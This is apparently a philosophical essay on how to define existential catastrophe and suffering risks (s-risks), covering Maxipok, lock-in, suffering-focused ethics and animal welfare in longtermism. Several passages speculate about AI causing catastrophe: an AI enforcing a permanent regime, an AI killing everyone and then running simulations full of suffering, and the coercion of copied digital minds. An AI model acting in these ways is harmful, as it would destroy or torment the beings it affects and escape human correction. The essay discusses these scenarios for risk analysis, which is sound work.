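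The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be vastly better than almost all others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of matter and energy. If valorium is more than a thousand times as good as the other things people are likely to make, a future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless is little evidence that people would fail to make valorium, because people can deliberately make rare arrangements, as they do with cars.

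The evidence about experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But the perceived strength of light and sound rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests pleasure might have a narrower range too. Human experience may also be a poor guide to what designed minds could feel. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best is so extreme.

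They think Dichotomy would probably fail even if it were. Different groups might settle different parts of space, with some making valorium and others making something worthless. The value of the future could then be anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum, depending on how much each group controlled. Someone could improve it by slightly increasing the share controlled by groups that make valorium, without preventing any existential catastrophe.

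A defender of Maxipok could drop Dichotomy and say that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi answer that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself exactly and checking the copies against backups. The first groups to claim star systems might also be able to defend them for ever. These mechanisms are speculative, but a sceptic who doubts that anything except extinction lasts should also doubt that dictatorships could be permanent, and would therefore try only to prevent extinction.

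### How much of Maxipok is left

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can't be true or false. Bostrom had called it at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". The commenter argued that MacAskill and Assadi had refuted only a strong form of Maxipok, the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do impartial good should adopt it as a guiding principle, and that to show people should abandon the rule of thumb, they would have to show that some other rule leads to better decisions in practice.

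This seems right. Strong World Government shows that Maxipok can give a bad answer, but so can most useful rules. MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists work on "grand challenges", where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This standard covers more of what matters but is much harder to apply, because people would have to estimate small changes in the value of the whole future. Another commenter thought that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would find it far harder to agree on which values to promote.

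The first commenter also proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy: perhaps *most* lock-ins that predictably move the future away from the best outcomes leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes, and people following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. The rule could still be useful if there were exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a good civilisation and a worthless one.

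A third commenter questioned the argument about dividing up space. If space were divided among a vast number of groups instead of two or three, their differences might average out, so that most surviving futures were about equally good and nobody could do much to change the average. Avoiding extinction before the division would then matter most. Something close to Dichotomy would still hold, but only if nobody could influence what the groups had in common when they set out.

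### A narrow target

In his 2025 *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could matter more than making survival more likely. He suggests that humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, but that if it does, it should expect to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future.

If survival is exactly 80% likely and surviving futures achieve exactly 10% of the best feasible value, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the probability of a future worth 10 out of 100, a gain of 2. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise its value from 10 to 100 with a probability of 80%, a gain of 72, or 36 times as much. If survival were 95% likely and surviving futures achieved 5%, the ratio would be 361. These ratios compare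 solving each problem completely, and MacAskill thinks the future's quality is probably harder to influence, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that one mistake could destroy most of the value of even a rich and peaceful future without anyone noticing, which would help explain a figure as low as 10%. A society might treat conscious digital minds as property, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. It might fill the universe with blissful beings who never learn or achieve anything, which would be a great waste if knowledge and achievement matter, or with scholars, which could be a great waste if only pleasure matters. People could also design themselves to be content with a mediocre world, so being satisfied wouldn't show that they had avoided a mistake.

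Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is still 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as that. The model shows how a few flaws could remove most of a future's value, but it isn't evidence that they would. The result depends on multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, most futures would be fairly similar in value.

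Anyone who accepts the low figure also has to accept some alarming comparisons. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value in terms of gambles, so a guaranteed future worth half as much as the best is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. If a common-sense utopia achieves less than 10% of the possible value, one should hope for a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction rather than a guaranteed utopia. They add that it could still be wrong to *choose* such a gamble for other people. Many people will find it easier to believe that the utopia is worth more than 10% than to accept this.

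If MacAskill is right, though, the choice of baseline matters a lot for a definition with a threshold. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving into a future worth 10 on average. The expected value is 8. Now suppose a contented, mediocre civilisation worth 10 becomes permanent and safe. Humanity has lost 90% of its potential relative to the best feasible future, but gained 2 relative to the expected value. So a definition that compares outcomes with the best feasible future would count most ways humanity might survive as existential catastrophes, while Greaves's definition would count this one as a modest improvement.

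Greaves's definition can still count a loss that nobody would notice as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that 9% of the surviving futures are worth 100 and the rest about 1.1, which again makes an average of 10. If a law ruled out the great futures and changed nothing else, the people living under it might be as happy as anyone alive today, but the expected value would fall by 89%, to about 1.1. That would be an existential catastrophe if the threshold were 50%, but not if it were 90%.

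## Suffering on a vast scale

In most of the cases so far, extinction was the worst possible outcome, but a future full of misery could be worse than one with nobody in it. Researchers who fear such futures use the term "s-risks" (short for "suffering risks") for risks of suffering on an astronomical or cosmically significant scale.

*S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) introduces s-risks with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta is a copy of a human mind that runs on a small device, and her owner wants her to manage a smart home. When she refuses, Matt, whose job is to make such copies obey, speeds up her time so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. The same treatment of an immense population of such minds could be an s-risk, but Greta's ordeal isn't one because she is only one victim.

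Daniel uses the example of Matt and Greta to answer the objection that hardly anyone would fill the universe with suffering on purpose. Matt makes Greta suffer because he wants her to obey, not because he wants her to suffer. Similarly, people might create sentient programs that can't communicate, and never notice the programs' suffering. An AI with some unrelated goal might simulate sentient beings because the results are useful. Rivals competing for resources might cause suffering that none of them wanted. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni sorts s-risks into incidental ones, which are side effects of some other large project; agential ones, which powerful beings cause on purpose; and natural ones, which happen without anyone's involvement.

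All of this is speculative. Daniel thinks s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) also rates them as comparable to extinction in probability and severity. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Daniel worked, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue that vast suffering could come about in many ways, so the chance of at least one may be fairly high even if each is unlikely.

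Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a combined chance of almost 10%, but the proposed routes aren't independent. Most of them require computer programs to be capable of suffering, so if programs can't suffer, most of the routes are impossible. Althaus and Gloor also admit that an indifferent AI could create happy minds by accident. They reply that more arrangements of matter amount to strong suffering than to something people would value highly, which is plausible but hard to check.

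### How the definition changed

The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term. Tomasik (2015) argued in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that settling space would probably increase total suffering.

Under Daniel's 2017 definition, the suffering has to be severe and cosmic in extent, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The original version of Althaus and Gloor's essay set much the same standard. A civilisation that fills many galaxies could meet this standard surprisingly easily. If 10³⁵ people lived wonderful lives, except that one in a trillion had a terrible accident, 10²³ people would be badly injured, far more than have ever lived. A future that most people would be delighted with would then involve an s-risk, and the term "risk" suggests that it ought to be prevented.

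By August 2019 the Center had changed its wording, and it now defines s-risks as risks of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. It counts only suffering that people could influence, since there may be far more suffering that is beyond anyone's influence.

Suppose a utopia has a 90% chance and contains 1 unit of suffering, while a hell has a 1% chance and contains a million units. Expected future suffering is about 10,000 units. The suffering in the utopia is only 0.01% of that, so it no longer qualifies. The suffering in the hell clearly qualifies because it is about 100 times the expected amount.

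The new wording gives this result only if much worse futures are a real possibility. If the chance of the hell were one in a billion, expected suffering would be about 0.9 units, nearly all of it from the utopia, and the accidents would again count as "significant".

Nearly certain disasters also complicate the definition of an s-risk. Suppose a disaster has a 99% chance of happening and would cause 1,000 units of suffering, while everything else will cause 10. Expected suffering is already 1,000 units (990 from the disaster and 10 from everything else), and it would rise by only 1% if the disaster became certain. To count the disaster as an s-risk, one has to compare a future with it to a future without it. That difference is 1,000 units, which equals the total expected suffering.

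Even on that reading, a risk can stop counting as an s-risk because people learn something unrelated to it. A disaster that would cause 100 units of suffering is significant if people expect 50 in total, but not if they discover a separate danger that raises the total to 10,000. This makes sense for someone choosing what to work on, but it means "s-risk" describes a priority more than a kind of event.

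### Whether s-risks are existential risks

Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, also calls them "a special class of existential risks". According to the Center, Bostrom has used "hyper-existential catastrophe" for the same idea.

Daniel places s-risks on the later version of Bostrom's grid, which classifies risks by scope and severity. On that grid, an existential risk threatens all or nearly all future generations and would take away everything valuable in their lives. S-risks exceed this in scope because they could affect sentient life throughout the universe, and in severity because they would add terrible experiences as well as removing good ones.

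The Center wants to distinguish s-risks from existential risks. Althaus and Gloor object that Bostrom's definition groups extinction with vast suffering, although many value systems treat extinction as far from the worst outcome. They would reserve "existential risk" for "mere" extinction or failed potential. In their example, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. They count this as an s-risk, and as an existential risk only in the weak sense that the future would be better still if those 10²⁵ beings were happy too.

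The numbers support them, because there are 10 billion happy beings for every unhappy one. Each unhappy life would have to outweigh 5 billion happy ones for the event to destroy over half of the future's value.

Separating them is also useful in practice because they call for different work. Disaster shelters might prevent extinction, but they do little to make a surviving future better. Daniel imagines a guarantee that any superintelligent AI would shut down after 1,000 years. This guarantee would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, but it would stop an s-risk from lasting longer than that.

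However, two dangers can overlap even if they need different work. Daniel concedes on his page, as revised in June 2019, that some s-risks may not be existential risks, depending on what humanity's potential includes. On this view, painless extinction counts only as an existential risk, the 10²⁵ unhappy beings count only as an s-risk, and a universe of nothing but tortured minds counts as both.

This seems the best picture for most moral views, but how the circles overlap depends on one's values. For someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, any future with vast amounts of such suffering falls disastrously short of what was possible, so the suffering circle lies entirely inside the existential one.

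### Three test cases

Daniel imagines a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Let an empty universe be worth 0 and a completely happy one 100. If suffering counts *k* times as much as an equal amount of happiness, Daniel's universe is worth 75 − 25*k*.

| Weight of suffering (*k*) | Value of the universe | Loss compared with a completely happy universe |
|---|---|---|
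| 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 25 | 75% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | −175 | 275% |

If an existential catastrophe has to destroy more than half of humanity's potential, this universe qualifies as one for anyone who gives suffering even slightly more weight than happiness. If the threshold is 90%, it qualifies only for those who give suffering more than 2.6 times the weight of happiness. For those who give it more than 3 times the weight, the universe is worse than an empty one.

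These figures assume that people could have avoided the suffering. If the only alternative was an empty universe, anyone with a weight below 3 could regard Daniel's universe as humanity's full potential, and on that view the s-risk would have come true without an existential catastrophe. Someone with a weight of 10 would say that leaving the universe empty was the better option and that settling it was the catastrophe.

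A permanent slave state is an existential catastrophe under a lost-potential definition, but it may not be an s-risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* gives an inescapable global dictatorship as an example of a terrible future, but adds that not every dystopia is an s-risk, because an s-risk must involve suffering on an astronomical scale. Such a dictatorship might be an s-risk if it spread to other planets.

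Even on Earth, a regime that enslaved 10 billion people at a time for a billion years could ruin 10¹⁷ lives. This would vastly exceed all human suffering so far, so it would probably be an s-risk under the 2017 wording, unless the comparison also includes every animal that has ever suffered. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that somebody will create 10²⁵ equally unhappy beings in space. The expected number of victims there is 10²³, and the slave state would add only a millionth as many, so it would not be an s-risk under the later wording.

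In the remaining case, an AI kills everyone, which destroys humanity's potential, and then runs simulations full of suffering. Althaus and Gloor suggest, for example, that it might simulate Earth's past for scientific purposes. With enough simulations, this is also an s-risk under both wordings.

If an AI killed everyone and then tortured simulated copies of them, the outcome may not be extinction in Greaves's sense. If the copies are intelligent and sentient, then Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life has survived. Under her extinction definition, the AI would therefore have prevented an existential catastrophe by creating the copies, even though it tortures them.

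The broader definitions avoid this mistake but give the outcome the same label as painless extinction. Suppose humanity's future is worth 70, extinction is worth 0 and extinction followed by the simulations is worth −700. Painless extinction loses 70, while the other outcome loses 770, or 11 times as much. Someone who followed Maxipok, and so only minimised the chance of an existential catastrophe, would have no reason to prefer either outcome. This is the best argument for keeping a separate word for s-risks.

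### Giving priority to suffering

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. Moderate versions give suffering, say, 3 or 10 times as much weight as happiness. Stricter versions hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, and the strictest, negative utilitarianism, gives happiness no positive value of its own.

The basic thought is that relieving suffering is urgent in a way that creating happiness is not. Greta has a complaint against Matt, but nobody has a complaint when a happy mind is never created. A billion other happy minds wouldn't help Greta either, because she would still be in solitary confinement.

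The Center uses the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness a person thinks can balance a given amount of suffering. It compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets on the future. A few tickets win a utopia that almost everyone would welcome. Better-than-average tickets win a lot of happiness with perhaps some serious suffering, and bad ones win suffering on a scale never seen before. Buying more tickets makes sense only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the buyer's exchange rate. If the expected ratio is 5 to 1, someone with an exchange rate of 3 should want more tickets and someone with a rate of 10 should not.

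People who share the same values can therefore disagree about extinction because their forecasts differ. The Center accepts that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering in expectation, perhaps quite a lot more, if both count equally. It reports that some prominent effective altruists put the ratio at a million to one, which it considers much too high given how little anyone knows. At that ratio, extinction would be a terrible loss even for someone with an exchange rate of 1,000.

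Critics mainly object to what suffering-focused views imply about the end of the world. If no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, a painless end to all life would be better than a future with 10³⁵ wonderful lives and a single torture victim. Most people find that impossible to believe. Giving suffering a finite weight relative to happiness avoids this result, but it can still make an empty universe better than a mostly happy one. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, a universe that is 90% happiness and 10% suffering is worth 90 − 100 = −10.

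Defenders usually reject the actions this seems to recommend. The Center wants people with suffering-focused values to cooperate with those who want humanity to spread through space, because values legitimately differ and both sides gain from compromise. Tomasik likewise wants to make any intergalactic future a good one "without opposing others' spacefaring dreams". These positions are reassuring about what defenders would do, but they don't answer the objection that an empty universe wouldn't be better in the first place.

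A better reply is that giving suffering and happiness equal weight also has consequences that are hard to accept. It implies that a universe that is 51% bliss and 49% torture is better than an empty one, which many people would find almost as hard to believe. A moderate extra weight for suffering may be the least bad compromise.

### When the future is worse than extinction

Greaves's formula doesn't work for anyone who thinks the future has a negative expected value, such as −10. The formula counts an event as an existential catastrophe if the loss in expected value is more than a fraction α of the loss from painless extinction. If extinction has a value of 0, the loss from extinction is −10 − 0 = −10, which is a gain of 10. If α is 0.9, the threshold is 0.9 × −10 = −9, so any event with a loss greater than −9 qualifies, including one that leaves the expected value unchanged.

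| Event | Value of the future afterwards | Cost of the event | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future gets much worse | −100 | 90 | Yes |
| Nothing changes | −10 | 0 | Yes |
| The future gets much better | −2 | −8 | Yes |
| Painless extinction | 0 | −10 | No |

An event that changes nothing passes the test, and so does one that removes four fifths of the future's badness. Only events that improve the future by at least 9 units, such as extinction, fail it.

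Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She mentions that one reason people might reject this assumption is that they give strong priority to reducing suffering.

The word "enormously" matters here. Suppose the future has a 50.5% chance of being worth 100 and a 49.5% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 50.5 − 49.5 = 1, so extinction would be only slightly bad. An event that moves half a percentage point of probability from the good future to the bad one, as a single lost election might, reduces the expected value to 0. That is as great a loss as extinction, so the event counts as an existential catastrophe whatever α is.

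### Other benchmarks

Greaves leaves open which benchmark should replace extinction. She expects the answer to depend on why extinction wouldn't be so bad. If the reason is the harm humans do to animals, she suggests measuring catastrophes against the value of human lives alone. That doesn't help if humans are the ones suffering, as in a slave state, because the value of their lives may then be negative too.

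A simple repair is to ignore the minus sign when setting the threshold. If the future is worth −10, extinction makes a difference of 10 units, so an event has to reduce the future's value by more than 9 units to count. An event that changes nothing then doesn't count, and neither does extinction, but a takeover that reduces the value of the future from −10 to −20 does. This gives sensible answers for people who welcome extinction but dread a dictatorship. It doesn't help in the finely balanced case, where extinction makes a difference of only 1 unit and tiny shifts still count.

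A fixed benchmark would solve that problem. One could measure every loss against the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, say 100 units, and require a loss of more than 50. Half a percentage point of probability would then matter little. But extinction could fall below this threshold even for people who think it would be very bad. In the illustrative figures from MacAskill's argument, humanity has an 80% chance of a future worth 10, so extinction would be an expected loss of only 8 units. Lowering the threshold to 5 would include extinction again, along with many lesser setbacks.

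The later definition of s-risk suggests another benchmark, the suffering people already expect. This amount can't be negative, so the threshold never changes sign. But the benchmark leaves out happiness. Painless extinction can never count, however many wonderful lives it prevents, because it adds no suffering. Someone who cares about both happiness and suffering would need two labels, one for losing a good future and one for getting a terrible one.

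### Whether the suffering has to last

In a case Greaves calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a sadist tortures countless victims who all live this century. The torture can count as an s-risk because neither definition of s-risk includes a condition about how long the suffering lasts, but it isn't an existential catastrophe because it fails Greaves's permanence condition.

Now suppose the sadist tortures the same number of people in the same way, but spreads the victims evenly over the rest of humanity's future. The loss is now permanent, so it can be an existential catastrophe. But only the timing has changed, and it is hard to see why that would matter morally.

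Greaves describes adding a condition like permanence as a trade-off, since it makes a definition more informative but less simple and less widely applicable.

Greaves calls her case unrealistic, but it looks less far-fetched if minds can run on computers. If Matt put Greta through six months in five seconds, her mind was running about 3 million times as fast as his. A million minds at that speed would live through about 3 trillion years of solitary confinement in one calendar year. Daniel's imaginary safeguard, an AI that shuts down after 1,000 years, would come far too late for them. Such minds may never exist, but the AI-enforced dictatorships in Greaves's other examples are also speculative.

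Without the permanence condition, an event would still have to destroy a large fraction of the future's expected value, so ordinary wars and pandemics wouldn't qualify. The condition mainly excludes enormous but temporary losses, and the clearest example is a short period of astronomical suffering. Someone who studies permanent dictatorships can reasonably leave such cases out, but someone listing the worst things that could happen should include them, either by dropping "permanent" or by listing s-risks as well.

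## Animal suffering

Most of the beings who can suffer today are animals, yet every definition of existential catastrophe is about humanity. A definition can still take animals into account by counting the welfare of pigs and fish as part of what would be lost if humanity died out or lost its potential.

### Agents and patients

Philosophers distinguish moral agents from moral patients. A moral agent can respond to moral reasons, and a moral patient is any being whose welfare matters morally. Most adult humans are both, while a newborn baby or a pig is only a patient.

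Ord defines existential risk in terms of humanity because he sees humans as moral agents. In a passage of *The Precipice* quoted by Convergence Analysis, he says he doesn't want to exclude the environment, other animals or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. "It is not that I think only humans count," he writes. But he says humans are the only known beings who are "responsive to moral reasons and moral argument". If they fail, he thinks, the capacity to push the world towards what is best or just will also be lost.

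He made the same point in an EA Forum comment under a paper about animals. He wrote that the case for protecting humanity is strongest when we think of humanity as a moral agent with "immense instrumental value". He doesn't know whether most of the intrinsic value that people create in the long run will be human flourishing, animal flourishing or something else.

Someone who cared only about animals could accept Ord's definition word for word, taking humanity's potential to mean whatever people could still do for animals. Convergence Analysis offers a longer wording that makes this reading explicit by referring to the potential of humanity or its descendants "to cause morally valuable outcomes", but does not insist on it because the short version is easier to use. *Animals and Longtermism* argues similarly that longtermism need not centre on humans, since people can prioritise the far future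 for the sake of all sentient beings.

Greaves focuses on humans partly because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being. Her measure of the value of humanity's future still includes what people do to animals. Under an extinction definition, by contrast, animal welfare can affect how bad an event is but not whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

Ord values humanity because people can respond to moral reasons, so by his reasoning its value depends on how they behave. People can also ignore those reasons, and their treatment of animals so far is not encouraging.

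### How many animals there are

Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, report that each year people raise and kill about 70 billion chickens, 1.5 billion pigs, 1 billion sheep and goats, and 300 million cattle, or roughly nine land animals for every living person. People also kill about 90 billion farmed fish and catch another 1 to 3 trillion in the oceans. These counts come from sources published in 2019 and 2020. Browning and Veit note that the number of intensively farmed animals keeps increasing, so the current totals are probably higher.

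The figures are for animals killed in a year, not animals alive at one time, and a chicken raised for meat usually lives only a few weeks. Browning and Veit say that almost 75% of land vertebrates live in agricultural systems, but the true share is probably much lower, because they seem to have compared the number killed per year with an estimate of 100 billion land vertebrates alive at once.

Wild animals far outnumber farmed ones. O'Brien's *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism* (2024) cites estimates of at least 10 trillion vertebrates and perhaps more than a quadrillion, most of them wild. That is between about 1,000 and 100,000 for each person. Anthis and Paez's *Moral circle expansion* (2021) also gives a figure of perhaps a quintillion insects and other tiny animals, which may or may not be able to suffer.

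Browning and Veit point out that about a quadrillion fish and other aquatic vertebrates are alive now. A quadrillion is also a common low estimate of how many people will live in the future.

### How much each one counts

The importance of large numbers of animals depends heavily on how much a fish or a mouse counts compared with a human. One method is to weight animals by their number of neurons. O'Brien gives 86 billion neurons for a human brain and 70 million for a mouse brain, so a mouse would count for about 0.08% as much as a human.

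Browning and Veit find attempts to weight animals by neuron count unconvincing. Other researchers estimate an animal's welfare range, the difference in welfare between its best and worst states, relative to a human's. A commenter on *Longtermism and animals*, a forum post about Browning and Veit's work, says that one published set of welfare ranges fits a rule where an animal's weight is proportional to its neuron count raised to the power of 0.188. Under that rule, a mouse counts for about 26% of a human, over 300 times as much as it would if weight were proportional to neuron count itself. The commenter grants that people can reasonably doubt any particular exponent.

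Suppose, very roughly, that the average vertebrate counts as much as a mouse.

| Weight of a mouse | Animals' combined weight if there are 10 trillion vertebrates | Animals' combined weight if there are a quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% (proportional to neurons) | About the same as humanity's | About 100 times humanity's |
| 26% (exponent of 0.188) | About 330 times humanity's | About 33,000 times humanity's |

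Browning and Veit argue that animals outweigh humans by several orders of magnitude unless one gives them an implausibly low weight. They are replying to the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who guessed that leaving animals out of calculations about the far future changes the results by at most a factor of 10 or 100. If today's ratio of animals to people lasted, the top row would be consistent with Tarsney's guess and the bottom row would support Browning and Veit. Many vertebrates are small fish with fewer neurons than a mouse, so the top row's figures may be too high.

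The weights also don't show whether the animals' lives are good or bad. Browning and Veit think most intensively farmed animals probably experience more suffering than pleasure over their lives. Breeding sows often live in stalls too small to turn around in, and many chickens go lame because breeders have selected them for fast growth.

The evidence about wild animals is weaker. O'Brien infers that most of them have bad lives from the fact that many species produce huge numbers of offspring, nearly all of which die young. Few people have measured how wild animals actually fare. An influential 1995 paper by Yew-Kwang Ng seemed to prove that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature, but Ng and a colleague later corrected a mistake in the calculation and concluded that the balance could go either way (Browning and Veit 2022, chapter preprint).

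### Farming and wild suffering today

Factory farming could already be a moral catastrophe without being an existential catastrophe. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility, and sets the scale at about a million victims a year.

Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, then these deaths are as serious as killing a million people each year.

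Williams doesn't claim to know this. His main argument is that nearly every past society did terrible things without realising it, so the present one probably does too. He also calculates that if someone is 95% sure that each of 15 independent practices is not catastrophically wrong, they can be only about 46% sure (0.95¹⁵) that none of them is.

The practices may not be independent. A person who is wrong about which beings matter could be wrong about several practices at once, which would raise the chance that all 15 are acceptable. But Williams points out that some possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, and this lowers the chance that all 15 are acceptable. A commenter on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a post about his paper, objected that there is no single correct standpoint from which to judge a society. Williams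 addresses his argument to people who think there are objective moral truths, so the objection won't persuade them.

Slavery in the United States was a moral catastrophe on his definition, but people abolished it, so it wasn't an existential catastrophe under a lost-potential definition. Today's animal farming isn't one either, as long as people can still end it. The suffering it has already caused can't be undone, but potential concerns only what humanity could still achieve. Farming also isn't an existential catastrophe under an extinction definition, because humanity is still alive.

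Under an expected-value definition, whether the arrival of industrial farming was an existential catastrophe depends on how likely the practice is to last. Suppose the threshold is a loss of 50% of expected value, and humanity's future was worth 100 units before industrial farming began. Suppose also that the practice reduces that value by 1 unit if people end it by 2100 and by 60 if they never do. If it has a 10% chance of being permanent, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 units, far below the threshold. If it has a 90% chance, the expected loss is about 54 units, and its arrival was an existential catastrophe.

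Sentient animals existed for about half a billion years before humans did, so humanity didn't lose any potential when wild-animal suffering began. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future. Someone who thinks that nature contains far more suffering than happiness might say that the arrival of sentient animals reduced that value, unless the chance that people would eventually help them outweighed the suffering.

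### Making it permanent

Locking in animal suffering could be an existential catastrophe even if people flourished. Ord's category of "desired dystopias" includes a world that never recognises some serious injustice.

The value of a future with permanent animal farming depends heavily on the weight given to animals. Suppose that humanity's future would be worth 100 without animal farming and 100 − 150*w* with permanent farming, where *w* is the weight given to animals, from 0 (they don't count) to 1 (their suffering counts as much as an equal amount of human suffering).

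| Weight given to animals (*w*) | Value with permanent farming | Loss compared with the same future without farming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 70 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 90% |
| 2/3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | −20 | 120% |

If an existential catastrophe has to destroy more than half of humanity's potential, locking in animal farming counts as one for anyone who gives animals a weight above 1/3. If it has to destroy more than 90%, the weight must be above 0.6. At weights above 2/3, a future with animal farming locked in is worse than no future at all.

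An expected-value definition can give a different answer, because it depends on how likely people were to end farming without the lock-in. If the chance was even and *w* is 0.4, the expected value before the lock-in was 70, halfway between 100 and 40. The lock-in reduced it to 40, a loss of 43%, which is below even the lower threshold. The loss is 60% when measured against the best future that was still open.

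Under an extinction definition, no amount of permanent farming counts.

O'Brien argues that people can't rely on technology to end animal farming. Even if factories could make perfect meat without animals, consumers might prefer the "natural" kind, and farmers might go on raising animals indefinitely. People may also find new uses for animals, such as growing organs for transplant or breeding animals with weakened immune systems for medical research. He adds that settlers could take livestock to other planets, where farming might continue even after people on Earth had given it up.

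Wildlife could also spread through space. Settlers might create ecosystems on new planets, and some scientists propose sending microbes to distant worlds in the hope that complex life will evolve there. A badly cleaned spacecraft could also introduce microbes by accident.

O'Brien estimates that if 10 trillion wild animals a year die after one minute of net suffering each, nature produces nearly 20 million years of suffering annually. Another planet with the same annual suffering would add nearly 20 quadrillion years of suffering over a billion years. He estimates that animals raised and killed for food experience about 16 billion years of suffering annually. On these figures, reducing the chance of spreading wildlife to one planet by 0.1 percentage points would prevent as much expected suffering as ending all the suffering of animals used for food for more than a thousand years.

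The comparison depends on one minute of an animal's life, and a commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that one terrible minute shows little about whether the rest of that life was good. If wild animals usually have good lives, spreading them would be a benefit. Ord wrote in his comment that he isn't convinced the natural world has negative overall value, but that he wasn't recommending taking animals to other planets. He would leave that question to the Long Reflection.

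It is also doubtful that settlers would bring animals. People who could travel between the stars could probably make meat more cheaply without livestock and enjoy nature in virtual reality. Browning and Veit reply that new settlements might still use animals as an easy source of protein, and that even a few animals could quickly become many in a flourishing ecosystem. Nobody knows enough about the technology to resolve this.

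### Changing values first

Anthis and Paez call it an existential risk that future beings could be harmed by a lack of moral consideration, and they focus on suffering risks. As a remedy, they propose moral circle expansion, in which a community gives more moral consideration, even by mistake, to beings who used to get less than full consideration. *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* makes a similar case by distinguishing population risks, which affect how many beings exist, from quality risks, which affect how well they live. Preventing human extinction reduces a population risk but may not reduce a quality risk.

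Whether people's concern for animals is growing depends on how one measures it. Anthis and Paez report that about 87% of American adults think farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as much as humans can. Yet about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5–6% since 1999. People's choices harm more animals than ever, even though people say they care about more beings than before. Browning and Veit answer that we should compare the present with a world that had as many people but the old attitudes, where animals would probably be even worse off. That seems right, but it doesn't show that attitudes will improve fast enough.

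One objection to moral circle expansion is that a community could include beings who don't matter, leaving fewer resources for those who do. Anthis and Paez reply that past communities wrongly excluded groups far more often than they wrongly included them. But they also mention that some societies now care less about dead ancestors and supernatural beings. If these societies are right, their predecessors devoted many resources to beings who couldn't benefit, so wrongful inclusion may have been more common than Anthis and Paez suggest.

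Other critics doubt that the strategy works. Anthis and Paez cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2013 that people change their values anyway when they reflect, and that advocates of competing values may cancel each other out. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* warns that campaigns for a neglected group can backfire.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead has argued that helping animals on factory farms is relatively unimportant for the long-term future, because chickens, unlike humans, can't go on to improve the future after they are helped. O'Brien accepts that giving painkillers to farmed animals might have no lasting effect, but replies that abolishing factory farming would prevent suffering far into the future. Beckstead's argument relies on animals not being moral agents, so it doesn't apply to efforts to change what moral agents do.

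O'Brien also wants people to lock in concern for animals before they settle space, which would decide a question that Ord wants to leave open. Preventing people from spreading animal farming for now would be safer than making any set of values permanent.

### The extinction of other species

The extinction of another species is permanent, but it doesn't count under an extinction definition unless humans and their successors die out too. It could count through its effects on people, for example if the loss of pollinating insects caused a famine from which civilisation never recovered.

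The loss of a species may not reduce the total number of animals, which matters to someone who cares about the welfare of individual animals. O'Brien cites a 2020 report by the conservation organisation WWF, which found an average decline of 68% since 1970 in the vertebrate populations it monitored. But he notes that an invasive species can replace a native one without reducing the total, and that many small animals can replace a few large ones. Browning and Veit add that a warmer climate could let insects spread even as larger animals decline.

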